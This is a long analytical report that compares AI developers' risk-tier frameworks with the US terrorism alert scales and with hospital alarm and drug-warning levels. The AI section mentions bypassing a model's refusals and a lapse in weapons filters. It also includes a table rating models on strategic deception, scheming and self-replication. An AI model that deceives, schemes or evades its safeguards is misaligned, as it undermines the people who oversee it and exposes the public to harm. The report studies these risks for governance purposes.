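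One proposal is to sort AI systems by expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Nuclear power and aviation already use this approach. A capability test measures what a model can do, but not how many people would want to misuse it, how skilled they are, or how often they would get past its safeguards. These factors can change even if the model doesn't. A model already on sale becomes more dangerous if someone discovers a new way to bypass its refusals, and a scale based on expected harm would then move it up a tier. Such a scale could also have reflected the lapse in Anthropic's weapons filters.

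In an example of such tiers from Caputo and colleagues, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. If these judgements reflect a single limit on expected harm, they imply a range for how much worse the serious harm is. If the minor harm counts as 1 unit, the limit lies between 0.85 and 0.95 units. A 5% chance of the serious harm exceeds the limit, so that harm must count as more than 0.85 ÷ 0.05, or 17 units. A 1% chance doesn't exceed it, so the harm must count as less than 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95 units. Somebody has to choose a figure in that range, and Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should do so, not AI companies.

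They do not recommend a number of tiers or a spacing between them. They mention four tiers, labeled acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable, but only as an illustration. They write that the right number depends on how much risk society will tolerate and where the risk comes from.

Two of their other proposals do affect the number of tiers, and one of these concerns safeguards. A regulator could prescribe a package of safeguards for each tier, in which case it needs as many tiers as packages. Or it could set a risk budget and let developers choose any safeguards that keep the expected harm within it. A pure risk budget needs only one threshold, between acceptable and unacceptable risk, because developers decide everything else. Caputo and colleagues think prescribed safeguards may be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.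 If they are right, it makes sense to have more tiers now than may be needed later.

They also propose that safety buffers should grow from tier to tier, since mistakes do more harm at the top. With large buffers, a developer has to space its upper thresholds far apart, so the upper end of the scale has room for only a few wide tiers. If a developer puts thresholds at 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale, with buffers of 10 and 30 points, both thresholds take effect at 50 and no model can be in the tier between them.

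Caputo and colleagues accept that developers often can't estimate expected harm. They think numerical estimates work best for cyberattacks, because companies and governments already record incidents and attacks on weak systems are likely to appear before attacks on strong ones. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary too widely. For damage to public debate or fundamental rights, they doubt that numbers will ever work well. In such cases they recommend defining tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones, or by capabilities if scenarios don't work either.

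The final code is closer to current practice because it requires tiers based on capabilities, which most developers already use, and makes risk estimates optional. Requiring risk estimates and making capability tiers optional would be hard to justify at present, because an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and the company making it wants to launch.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety company, have a scheme that is easier to apply, with the same two lines and three zones for every risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. A model between the two lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A model beyond the red line is in the red zone, and the developer should suspend development,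 release or both.

The laboratory's staff classify a model by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its capabilities would make the harm possible. This includes some of the context that Caputo and colleagues want, without requiring a numerical estimate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applied the scheme to recent models in July 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line.

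| Risk area | Where the models fell in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offense | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |

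The staff also studied a seventh area, collusion between AI systems. The ratings are well out of date for current models, especially in cyber offense, but they show how the scheme works in practice. The scheme separated models usefully in self-replication and deception. In persuasion, most models had already crossed the low yellow line, so the label did little to distinguish them. In biology and chemistry, the staff, like Anthropic, could not rule out the higher tier.

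The yellow line works as a full capability threshold because crossing it changes what the developer should do, even though the laboratory calls it an early warning. Each of the three zones has its own response.

Unlike a model beyond the red line, a Critical model can be released by OpenAI if the safeguards are good enough, so models can accumulate in its top tier and it may need another one above. A developer that obeyed the red line would never release a model beyond it, so three tiers could be enough indefinitely. But if the developer found a way to continue safely, as OpenAI believes it did with Astra, it would also have to consider adding a tier.

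### What a common number would achieve

Several groups want common standards to replace the separate company scales. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each, and publish the levels within six months. The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's three nuclear hazard categories and biologists' four biosafety levels, which don't point to one number of tiers. A nuclear facility's category also depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure far more easily than an AI model's ability to help an attacker.

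A common scale would mainly help readers compare models from different developers. A reader who compares labels for CBRN weapons will think a Critical model at Amazon is more dangerous than a High one at OpenAI, when the two may be equally capable. Caputo and colleagues add that society bears the combined risk from all developers, and that governments can't work out the total if each company measures its share differently. Common tiers would also make some existing promises easier to check. Google, for example, may use weaker security than it recommends if other developers protect similar models to the same degree, and outsiders can't judge whether they do without an agreed meaning of "similar".

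But most of this benefit comes from common definitions, and companies can use the same number of tiers without sharing definitions. OpenAI and Google both have three tiers for CBRN weapons, but OpenAI divides them by who gets help and with what kind of weapon, while Google divides them by the scale of harm. A model could be in the middle tier at one company and the top tier at the other. Amazon and OpenAI are easier to compare, even though Amazon has two tiers and OpenAI three, because one of Amazon's thresholds roughly matches one of OpenAI's.

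A common number would also fit some risk domains badly. Biological weapons divide fairly naturally into known and novel agents, which gives three tiers. Cyberattack capability could be divided at many points, from saving an expert an hour to breaking into a hardened system unaided. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI and Microsoft have no thresholds, and Google has one that it calls exploratory. If a regulator required three tiers in every domain, developers would have to invent two thresholds for manipulation with very little evidence, and they might set one that most models have already crossed, as happened in Shanghai.

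OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Common measurements are a more promising place to begin than a common number of tiers, because developers could report on the same scale and still set different thresholds.

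OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by one such measurement, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki published some of OpenAI's internal figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Perplexity could show whether two developers are at a similar stage, but it is a poor basis for tiers in a particular risk domain. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in hacking ability, because later training adds skills that perplexity doesn't measure.

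Any number written into a standard could also become outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to its first Critical one in about seven months. If a standard had fixed OpenAI's three tiers in February 2026, it would have had no unreached tiers left by September, long before its first review. The code avoids this by requiring one more tier than the model has reached. Regulators could keep that rule and add a shared threshold in each domain where developers already roughly agree, starting with help for novices in making biological weapons. Developers could then add their own thresholds above or below the shared one.

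## The US colour-coded terrorism alerts and what replaced them

The United States has changed the number of levels on its national terrorism scale twice. From 2002 to 2011, the federal government rated the threat on five colour-coded levels. It then replaced these with two levels of alert. It had issued neither kind of alert by 2015, when it added a third, lower level.

### Five colors, two of them used nationally

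Tom Ridge, then the White House's director of homeland security, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Green meant a low risk of attack, blue ("guarded") a general risk, yellow ("elevated") a significant risk, orange a high risk and red a severe risk.

The Attorney General set the level at first. From early 2003 the Secretary of Homeland Security set it after consulting a council of senior officials, and the president would decide if they disagreed. Officials considered whether the intelligence was credible, whether other sources corroborated it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how bad an attack could be. But they had no rule for turning the answers into a color. *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not documented its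 procedures and that DHS officials considered the process "inherently judgmental and subjective".

The definitions were vaguer than they needed to be. The Stanford researchers Shapiro and Cohen note in *International Security* (2007) that a federal plan from January 2001 had described in detail what intelligence would trigger each level of alert. The new scale also combined the probability of an attack with its severity. The American Psychological Association objected that this was confusing and suggested rating the two separately.

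| Dates | Coverage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| September 10–24, 2002 | Whole country | Orange |
| February 7–27, 2003 | Whole country | Orange |
| March 17–April 16, 2003 | Whole country | Orange |
| May 20–30, 2003 | Whole country | Orange |
| December 21, 2003–January 9, 2004 | Whole country | Orange |
| August 1–November 10, 2004 | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | Orange |
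| July 7–August 12, 2005 | Mass transit | Orange |
| August 10–13, 2006 | Flights from the UK to the US | Red |
| From August 10, 2006 | Other commercial flights, joined on August 13 by those from the UK | Orange |

Only yellow and orange applied to the whole country. The country was at orange for about 93 days, roughly 3% of the nine years, and at yellow for the rest. The federal government never used green or blue, and it used red once, for three days, on one set of air routes. Michael Chertoff, who succeeded Ridge as Secretary of Homeland Security, later recommended fewer levels. CBS News' *Panel Urges Revised Color Terror Alerts* quotes him as saying the lower ones were "unlikely to be achieved in any reasonable period of time".

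### Who acted on an orange alert

The scale's designers meant each colour to prompt specific actions. Agencies and local officials were to spend a year planning their response to each level, and the council would then choose the level that produced the response it wanted. Shapiro and Cohen found that the agencies and localities, busy with more urgent matters, never wrote these plans. The scale was binding on federal civilian agencies but voluntary for states, cities and businesses.

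GAO surveyed 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories about what they did during the three orange alerts between March 2003 and January 2004. Twenty-six agencies and 43 states and territories replied. Sixteen of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states said they had learned of at least one change in the alert level from the news media before DHS told them.

Many agencies and states also received little guidance. In the last of the three alerts, 8 of 25 agencies and 17 of 42 states got information on when an attack might come, and 7 agencies and 23 states got advice on preventing one. Most of these figures were better than those for the earlier alerts. When asked what would have helped, 24 of the 25 agencies chose information on timing.

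More than half of the federal agencies said they kept security high whatever the color, so an orange alert changed little. Some agencies increased patrols or took other extra steps. Of 26 agencies, 16 reported extra costs, ranging from about $190 a day to about $3.7 million. For most of those 16, the two alerts in the spring of 2003 together cost less than 1% of that year's homeland security funding.

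The cost data were too rough to add up and left out indirect costs, such as staff diverted from other work. Two much larger public estimates were even weaker. The U.S. Conference of Mayors put the cost to cities at $69.5 million a week, based on replies from only 12% of its members. A think-tank director estimated a national cost of $1 billion a week by dividing a wartime security budget by the number of weeks it covered.

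The trend in costs is probably more reliable than the amounts. Average daily costs fell between the first and third alerts at 11 of the 15 agencies that reported them for both. Five of the 11 said this was because they had been raising their everyday level of security. The gap between yellow and orange therefore shrank, although the definitions of the colors stayed the same.

Some agencies and states told GAO that staying at orange for more than a few days drained their security staff, a problem they called "code-orange alert fatigue". This is different from alarm fatigue, because an agency could take every alert seriously and still run out of guards.

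Crime figures are better evidence that some police forces did respond. In *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (2005), Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied daily crime in Washington from March 2002 to July 2003. Crime was about 7% lower on orange days, with an especially large fall in the district that includes the National Mall. They controlled for subway ridership to check whether crime fell only because fewer people were out. They had no daily figures for police on duty, so the change in policing is an inference, but it is the most plausible explanation. The study covers the first four alerts in a city that was an obvious target.

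The response weakened sooner elsewhere. Phoenix put its police on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert but stayed at yellow for later ones because it had received no specific information.

The public knew about the alerts but mostly did not act on them. In polls that Shapiro and Cohen collected, mainly from 2003, 73% of people could name the current level and 57% found the system useful, but only 9% had changed their routines. The 9% figure is weaker evidence against the system than it seems, because during the alert over the 2003 holidays the government told people to go ahead with their visits and trips. Most of those who changed nothing were therefore following official advice.

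### Why trust declined

Shapiro and Cohen argue that the system failed because people lost confidence in it. The federal government could not order states or companies to take precautions, so an alert had to convince them that the precautions were worth the cost. Shapiro and Cohen describe this with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack in a given month, and the government issues an alert before 80% of attacks but also in 5% of the months when no attack is coming. After an alert, the chance of an attack is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14%. If people come to believe that the government issues alerts in 20% of quiet months, an alert raises their estimate to only about 4%.

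The chance also has to be divided among the possible targets. If an alert covers 1,000 equally likely targets, a 14% chance of an attack gives each owner a 0.014% chance of being hit. If it covers ten, each has a 1.4% chance, which might justify hiring extra guards. A nationwide alert therefore gave any one police chief or company little reason to spend money. More colors would have helped only if officials had reserved some for threats that were more certain or more narrowly targeted.

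A successful alert can also damage trust. If extra security deters an attacker, the public sees only that nothing happened, and the next alert is less believable. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, since people can see whether the storm arrives.

Suspicion of political motives made matters worse. By August 2004, about 40% of Americans thought the level was raised at least partly for political reasons. President Bush's approval rating tended to rise by nearly three percentage points after major terrorism warnings, even after allowing for the economy and other events. This helps explain the suspicion, though it doesn't show that anyone raised the level to improve his rating.

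DHS also broke its own rule for raising the alert level. In September 2003, it decided to raise the level only when it had credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. In July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for mass transit while saying it had no specific, credible information about such an attack.

Shapiro and Cohen wanted DHS to negotiate a list of possible measures with states and companies in advance, and to agree on what kind of intelligence would justify each one. The government could then declare orange in one region and ask for measures A, B and C there. The color alone would require only cheap steps, such as updating emergency phone numbers. Shapiro and Cohen did not propose changing the number of levels. Anthropic similarly separated its capability thresholds from its safeguard standards in 2024.

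### The 2009 task force

In July 2009, Janet Napolitano, President Obama's Secretary of Homeland Security, gave a bipartisan task force 60 days to review the system. The task force included mayors, governors, police chiefs and security experts, and it heard from Ridge and Chertoff.

Half of the task force's members thought the colours were clear and powerful enough to remain part of the alerts, and half thought they had lost too much credibility. The members agreed that if graded levels stayed, there should be three, with "guarded" as the normal one. According to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system*, the other two could be "elevated" and "high alert". The task force described public attitudes to the existing system as indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst.

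The three-level proposal would have removed green and blue, which officials had never used, and called the normal level "guarded". The scale would then have included only the three levels that officials had been willing to use.

In the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Fran Townsend, one of the task force's leaders, reported that the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services but poorly for the public. This fits the evidence from Washington's police and is a reason not to judge a scale only by whether the public responds to it.

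Townsend said the alert level "goes up, but it doesn't necessarily have a system for going down". The members discussed whether it should fall automatically or when certain conditions were met. They wanted the Secretary to explain publicly why any raised level had to continue.

One member of the council that received the findings thought New York, Washington and probably most other big cities had been at orange since 2001. The chairman, William Webster, replied that most of the country was at yellow and aviation was at orange. New York City had set its own level at orange for at least part of that time, so the confusion was understandable.

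### Which faults came from having five levels

Green and blue were the clearest sign that the scale had too many levels. They were two of its five levels, but they were never used. They also made yellow look like a moderately raised level, although it was the lowest the country ever had.

The levels were also hard to tell apart. Mayer (2015), in *Back to the future on security alerts*, asks what the difference was between a significant, a high and a severe risk. Having fewer levels means people have fewer distinctions to make, but it doesn't explain the ones that remain. A scale with only "significant" and "high" would have left the public just as unsure about the difference between those two.

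Other alert systems suggest that the US system's lack of set actions mattered more than its number of levels. The US military's DEFCON system also has five levels, but each change requires military units to follow particular procedures, as Schneier notes in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*. In the mid-2000s, France had four levels of terrorism alert, with set security measures for each. Australia also had four levels but no set measures, and people complained, as they did in the United States, that its alerts were too general. Britain did not make its threat levels public at the time.

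In one respect, the American scale had too few levels. In February 2003, with a war in Iraq approaching, the country was already at orange. An official told reporters that the administration did not want to go to red, which would mean closing public facilities and could cause panic. The government lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it again when the war began, which it did 18 days later. It publicly attributed the change to a review of the intelligence and the end of the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca.

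The system had five colors, but in practice officials could raise the alert only one step above normal, to orange, and they had already done so. A usable level between orange and red would have let them announce a higher threat without first announcing a lower one. When OpenAI was developing Astra, its framework had a similarly wide gap between High and Critical.

When DHS lowered the national alert to yellow in January 2004, it in effect created an intermediate level by asking some cities, transit systems, and nuclear and chemical plants to maintain heightened security. Officials told GAO that these places were not at orange, but did not name the arrangement. One federal agency never found out whether Washington was included, so it paid to keep its orange measures in place for another week.

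### Why lowering an alert was hard

An official who lowers an alert just before an attack will get the blame, but few people will object if the alert stays in place too long, because the burden is spread over many agencies and travelers. Having fewer levels doesn't change these incentives, so an official with two levels can be just as reluctant to choose the lower one as an official with five.

The aviation alert stayed at orange for so long that orange became the normal level for flying. DHS raised most commercial flights to orange in August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners, and they were still at orange when the task force reported three years later.

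The 2004 and 2005 alerts ended partly because the extra security had become permanent. When DHS lowered the level for financial firms in November 2004, it cited lasting protections added since August. It gave a similar reason for lowering the transit alert the following year. This can be a good way to end an alert, but it makes the return to yellow misleading, because yellow now included some of the security previously used at orange.

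### Two levels of alert, neither used

In April 2011, Napolitano replaced the colors with the National Terrorism Advisory System. According to a DHS fact sheet published by the West Virginia Emergency Management Division, an "elevated" alert warned of a credible threat whose timing and location were known only in general terms. An "imminent" alert warned of a credible, specific and impending threat, or of an attack in progress. DHS could send an alert to the whole public or only to the police or businesses affected.

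The new system corrected several faults that had little to do with the number of levels. It based its levels on how specific the threat was instead of on undefined words for risk. Each alert would summarize the threat and recommend what people should do. Salisbury University's guide to the system also describes a "sunset provision" that gives each alert an expiry date. An alert would therefore end unless officials extended it, whereas under the old system it continued until they ended it.

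If the normal state of having no alert counts as a level, the new system had three levels, as the task force had recommended, so the number changed less than it seems. The requirements for leaving the lowest level changed more. "Elevated" had been the official description of yellow, the level on every ordinary day since 2002. An "elevated" alert now required a credible threat and a reason for people to take protective measures.

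DHS issued no alerts in the next four and a half years, a period that included the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 and the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015), a Stanford thesis comparing the two systems, describes the newer one as "silent since its inception".

One possible explanation is that no threat met the standard. DHS said it had continually checked intelligence against the criteria, and a scale for rare emergencies should go unused most of the time. But officials may also have been unwilling to use the scale. In one exercise about a plot to set off a radioactive bomb in the financial sector, the participants all opposed telling the public. Caryn Wagner, who chaired a committee of intelligence professionals, asked whether the criteria were so narrow that DHS would probably never issue an alert.

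DHS still shared some threat information when it issued no alerts. *Jeh Johnson wrong on DHS terror alert system*, a letter published by Federal News Network, disputed how Johnson, Napolitano's successor, had described the unused system. The writer pointed out that officials could also share threats through intelligence bulletins, conference calls and public statements. This is fair, but some of these channels reach only officials and selected companies, so threats could rise and police could respond while the public scale stayed the same.

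### The bulletin

Johnson added a third category, the bulletin, on December 16, 2015. According to Police Magazine, DHS wanted a way to tell the public about broader terrorism trends when the facts didn't justify an alert but extra precautions might make sense. The first bulletin concerned self-radicalized people who could attack with little or no notice. Such attackers fit the alert criteria badly, because the overall danger can grow without there being a specific plot to detect.

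Once the colors were gone, the scale had no level for this kind of danger. Yellow had covered it, but so vaguely and for so long that people learned almost nothing from it. The bulletin was better because it described the threat in words and had an expiry date.

But expiry dates work only if officials are willing to let a warning lapse. Security Sales & Integration's *DHS Reissues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* describes a renewal in May 2018. If DHS keeps renewing a general warning, it starts to resemble the old yellow level. Still, each renewal requires a new decision and a new text, so readers can see what has changed.

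DHS also struggled to keep the new category distinct in people's minds. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022) is about a bulletin. DHS had separate criteria for bulletins and alerts, but readers of the headline would have assumed that it had issued an alert, the more serious kind of warning.

As of early December 2026, DHS appears never to have issued either an elevated or an imminent alert. Its most recent known advisory under the system is a June 2025 bulletin, issued during the Israel-Iran conflict. It warned of a "heightened threat environment" and expired that September. Iowa Homeland Security's *DHS issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin amid Israel-Iran conflict* (2025) includes the department's statement that there were no specific credible threats against the country, which is why a bulletin was the right category.

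DHS did not issue another advisory when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion piece by a former intelligence official, called the silence hard to justify because the danger of retaliation was at least as great as in 2025. The advisory website carried a notice that staff were not updating it because of a lapse in government funding.

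There were obstacles besides funding. On March 7, *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (Jao, Hesson and Bose, 2026) reported that the White House had stopped a federal bulletin on the heightened threat, at least for the time being. Ten days later, The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) reported that there was still no update, despite several violent attacks in the United States since the war began. In September, ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) described a federal warning that its reporters had seen, but did not identify it as part of the advisory system.

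Critics suspected the White House of raising the threat level for political reasons in 2004, and critics in 2026 complained that the government was keeping quiet about a threat. Changing the number of levels did not solve either problem, because officials still had wide discretion over when to use them. A rule requiring DHS to publish its assessment within a few days of certain events, such as the start of a war, would have dealt with the silence more directly.

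### What removing the levels did

The US could drop green and blue without losing anything, because it had never rated a threat at those levels. A company could likewise drop a tier from its frontier safety framework if none of its current or future models could fall into it. This reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI's Medium level, because OpenAI gave some of its models that rating.

Removing yellow had a larger effect. The public had ignored it, much as a developer might ignore a tier that carries no duties, so keeping it unchanged would have achieved little. But once DHS removed it, the threshold for the lowest remaining level was so high that DHS never used that level, and the scale could no longer show a general rise in danger. DHS eventually added a lower category with a narrower purpose and more information than yellow, which was better than either keeping yellow or having nothing below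 an alert.

Google's tracked levels and DHS bulletins both fill a gap below a high threshold, but only the tracked levels come with duties.

The comparison has limits. Terrorists can change their plans in response to a warning, and the federal government was trying to persuade millions of people it did not control. An AI developer mostly sets rules for its own staff, so it can require specific actions much more easily than DHS could. It also has less need to lower a rating, since a model doesn't usually become less capable.

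A developer may still want to lower a model's tier if it treated the model as dangerous only because its tests could not rule that out. Expiry dates like those on terrorism alerts would be risky here, because the protections would lapse unless somebody acted. A safer rule would set a date for new tests and keep the protections in place until the results justified removing them.

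## Hospital alarms: what happened when priorities were added or removed

Hospital computers log each alarm and often what staff did about it, so researchers can measure responses to a warning scale far better than GAO could with terrorism alerts. Some hospitals have added or removed alarm levels and recorded what changed.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after hearing many needless ones, can be fatal. In 2010, the US press reported the death of a hospital patient whose monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

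In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors had four levels for changes in a patient's condition: crisis (three beeps, repeated), warning (two beeps), advisory (one beep) and message (silent text). They produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

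The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the sensors, accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the figure for a typical patient could be quite different. Alarms at the highest level, crisis, were not much more reliable. About 82% of the alarms that the hospital set to crisis by default were false.

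Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the guideline threshold for drug treatment.

Some of the noise came from the hospital's own choice of levels. The manufacturer had set one rhythm, which needs no treatment according to guidelines, to appear as a silent message. The hospital raised it to a warning, and staff heard 4,361 more alarms that month, none of which accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

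Where a threshold was set could matter just as much. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's upper limit was 130. In six days, the monitor gave 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate, plus about as many for an irregular rhythm that staff already knew about. A nurse could have stopped most of these alarms by raising the limit to 150 and setting the rhythm alarm to silent.

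### Whether nurses respond more slowly

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague. By this standard, 87% of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

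They then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room.

| Alarms from the same patient in the past two hours that needed no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
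| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but the study can't show that fatigue caused it. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were, and only 27 of the intensive care alarms fell in the highest group. The nurses may also have been making a sensible guess. If a patient's last 80 alarms needed no response, the next one probably doesn't either, though it is dangerous to miss the rare alarm that does.

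In intensive care, 95% of the heart rate alarms were correct, but only 1% needed action. Bonafide and colleagues did not test whether nurses slow down more after false alarms or after correct ones that need no action. The answer would help in designing AI frameworks, because a rating like OpenAI's old Medium was usually correct but required no action.

A larger and more recent study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), found much less slowing. It analyzed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132 seconds. The study estimates that 100 more alarms an hour would add less than a second to the time for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff evidently could tell the levels apart and kept confirming serious ones quickly,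 although confirming an alarm is not the same as helping the patient.

### Sorting drug warnings into levels

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system can warn that the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One hospital sorted the warnings by severity, and the other showed them all the same way. The study covered 71,350 warnings over a year beginning in February 2004.

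Doctors accepted 29% of drug interaction warnings at the hospital that sorted them by severity and 10% at the hospital that did not. Accepting a warning meant changing the orders to avoid the interaction. For the most severe warnings, the rates were 100% and 34%. For moderately severe ones, they were 29% and 10%.

The 100% figure doesn't measure whether doctors paid more attention, because the software blocked the order until the doctor dropped one of the drugs. The block also can't explain much of the overall difference, because only 0.2% of the warnings at that hospital were in the top level, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009).

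The result for moderately severe warnings is more interesting because doctors at the hospital that sorted warnings by severity could still override these, and did so most of the time. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how the levels worked in 31 outpatient practices in the same hospital group.

| Level | What the clinician had to do | Warnings in a year | Accepted |
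|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | Drop one of the drugs | 73 | 100% |
| 2 | Drop one, or give a reason for keeping both | 3,770 | 46% |
| 3 (least severe) | Nothing; the warning appeared beside the order | 12,760 | Not applicable |

Clinicians had 3,843 interruptions with the three levels, 77% fewer than the 16,603 they would have had if every warning had interrupted them. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the hospital comparison, gives the reduction as the likely reason that doctors accepted more of the moderate warnings.

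This explanation is uncertain because accounts of the unsorted hospital conflict. Patient Safety Solutions states that the hospital's warnings did not interrupt doctors. If so, the sorted hospital did better because its warnings required a response, not because they interrupted doctors less. But Paterno describes an older system in the same group that interrupted doctors for every interaction and made them type a reason for each override, which fits the slide's explanation better. The two hospitals also had different doctors, so the warnings may not explain the whole gap.

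Severity labels alone seem to have little effect on whether clinicians accept a warning. Thomas Isaac and colleagues found that more than 2,500 clinicians using a commercial prescribing system accepted 9.2% of drug interaction warnings. The clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept a high-severity warning than a milder one. In Hagland's *One on One with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center Researcher Thomas Isaac*, Isaac said he was a little surprised by how small the difference was.

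### Removing the middle level in Boston

Boston Medical Center instead removed an alarm level. Its staff had noticed that most of the noise on a heart ward came from "warning" alarms, which sounded for problems such as a slightly fast or slow heart rate and stopped by themselves when the rate returned to normal. Nurses usually waited for them to stop. Since nobody dealt with the cause, the same alarms kept coming back.

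In a six-week trial, the hospital decided that every audible alarm should require immediate action. *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, by ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical devices, explains that staff split up the warning level, turning some of its alarms into silent on-screen messages and moving others, including those for a fast or slow heart rate, up to crisis. A nurse who heard a crisis alarm had to check on the patient, then either treat the patient or adjust the alarm's settings to suit them.

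The number of audible alarms fell by 89%, from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000, or from an average of about nine a minute to one. Moving alarms to a higher level made the ward quieter because nurses, who could ignore a badly set alarm all day under the old rule, now found it less work to fix it than to leave it.

The hospital made other changes at the same time, so the new levels don't explain the whole drop in alarms. It lowered the limit for a slow heart rate from 50 beats a minute to 45 and raised the limit for a fast one from 120 to 130. Nurses also replaced the sensors on patients' skin every day, which reduced false readings. The hospital even added an audible alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center Reduces Cardiac Unit Alarms by 89%*. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each change contributed.

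ECRI reports no negative effect on patient safety, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that staff attributed no adverse events to the changes. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because deaths from missed alarms are rare and one ward might well have none in six weeks under either system. The hospital's head of clinical engineering said in PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff responded more to the alarms that remained. His impression is informed and plausible, but he did not give response times. The hospital was satisfied enough to extend the approach to its nine other heart-monitoring areas.

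### Removing a level and changing nothing else

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore provides a simpler test. In January 2014 it stopped showing doctors drug-interaction warnings of "intermediate" severity and kept the "severe" ones. It did not change how the remaining warnings looked or what doctors had to do about them. All the warnings for an order appeared in one window, in the same font and color, and a doctor could dismiss them all with one click.

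*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. It looks separately at orders that triggered only one warning, so that it is clear which warning the doctor was responding to. Among these orders, interaction warnings fell from 19,217 to 4,461. Acceptance nearly doubled but remained very low, rising from 2.1% to 3.9%.

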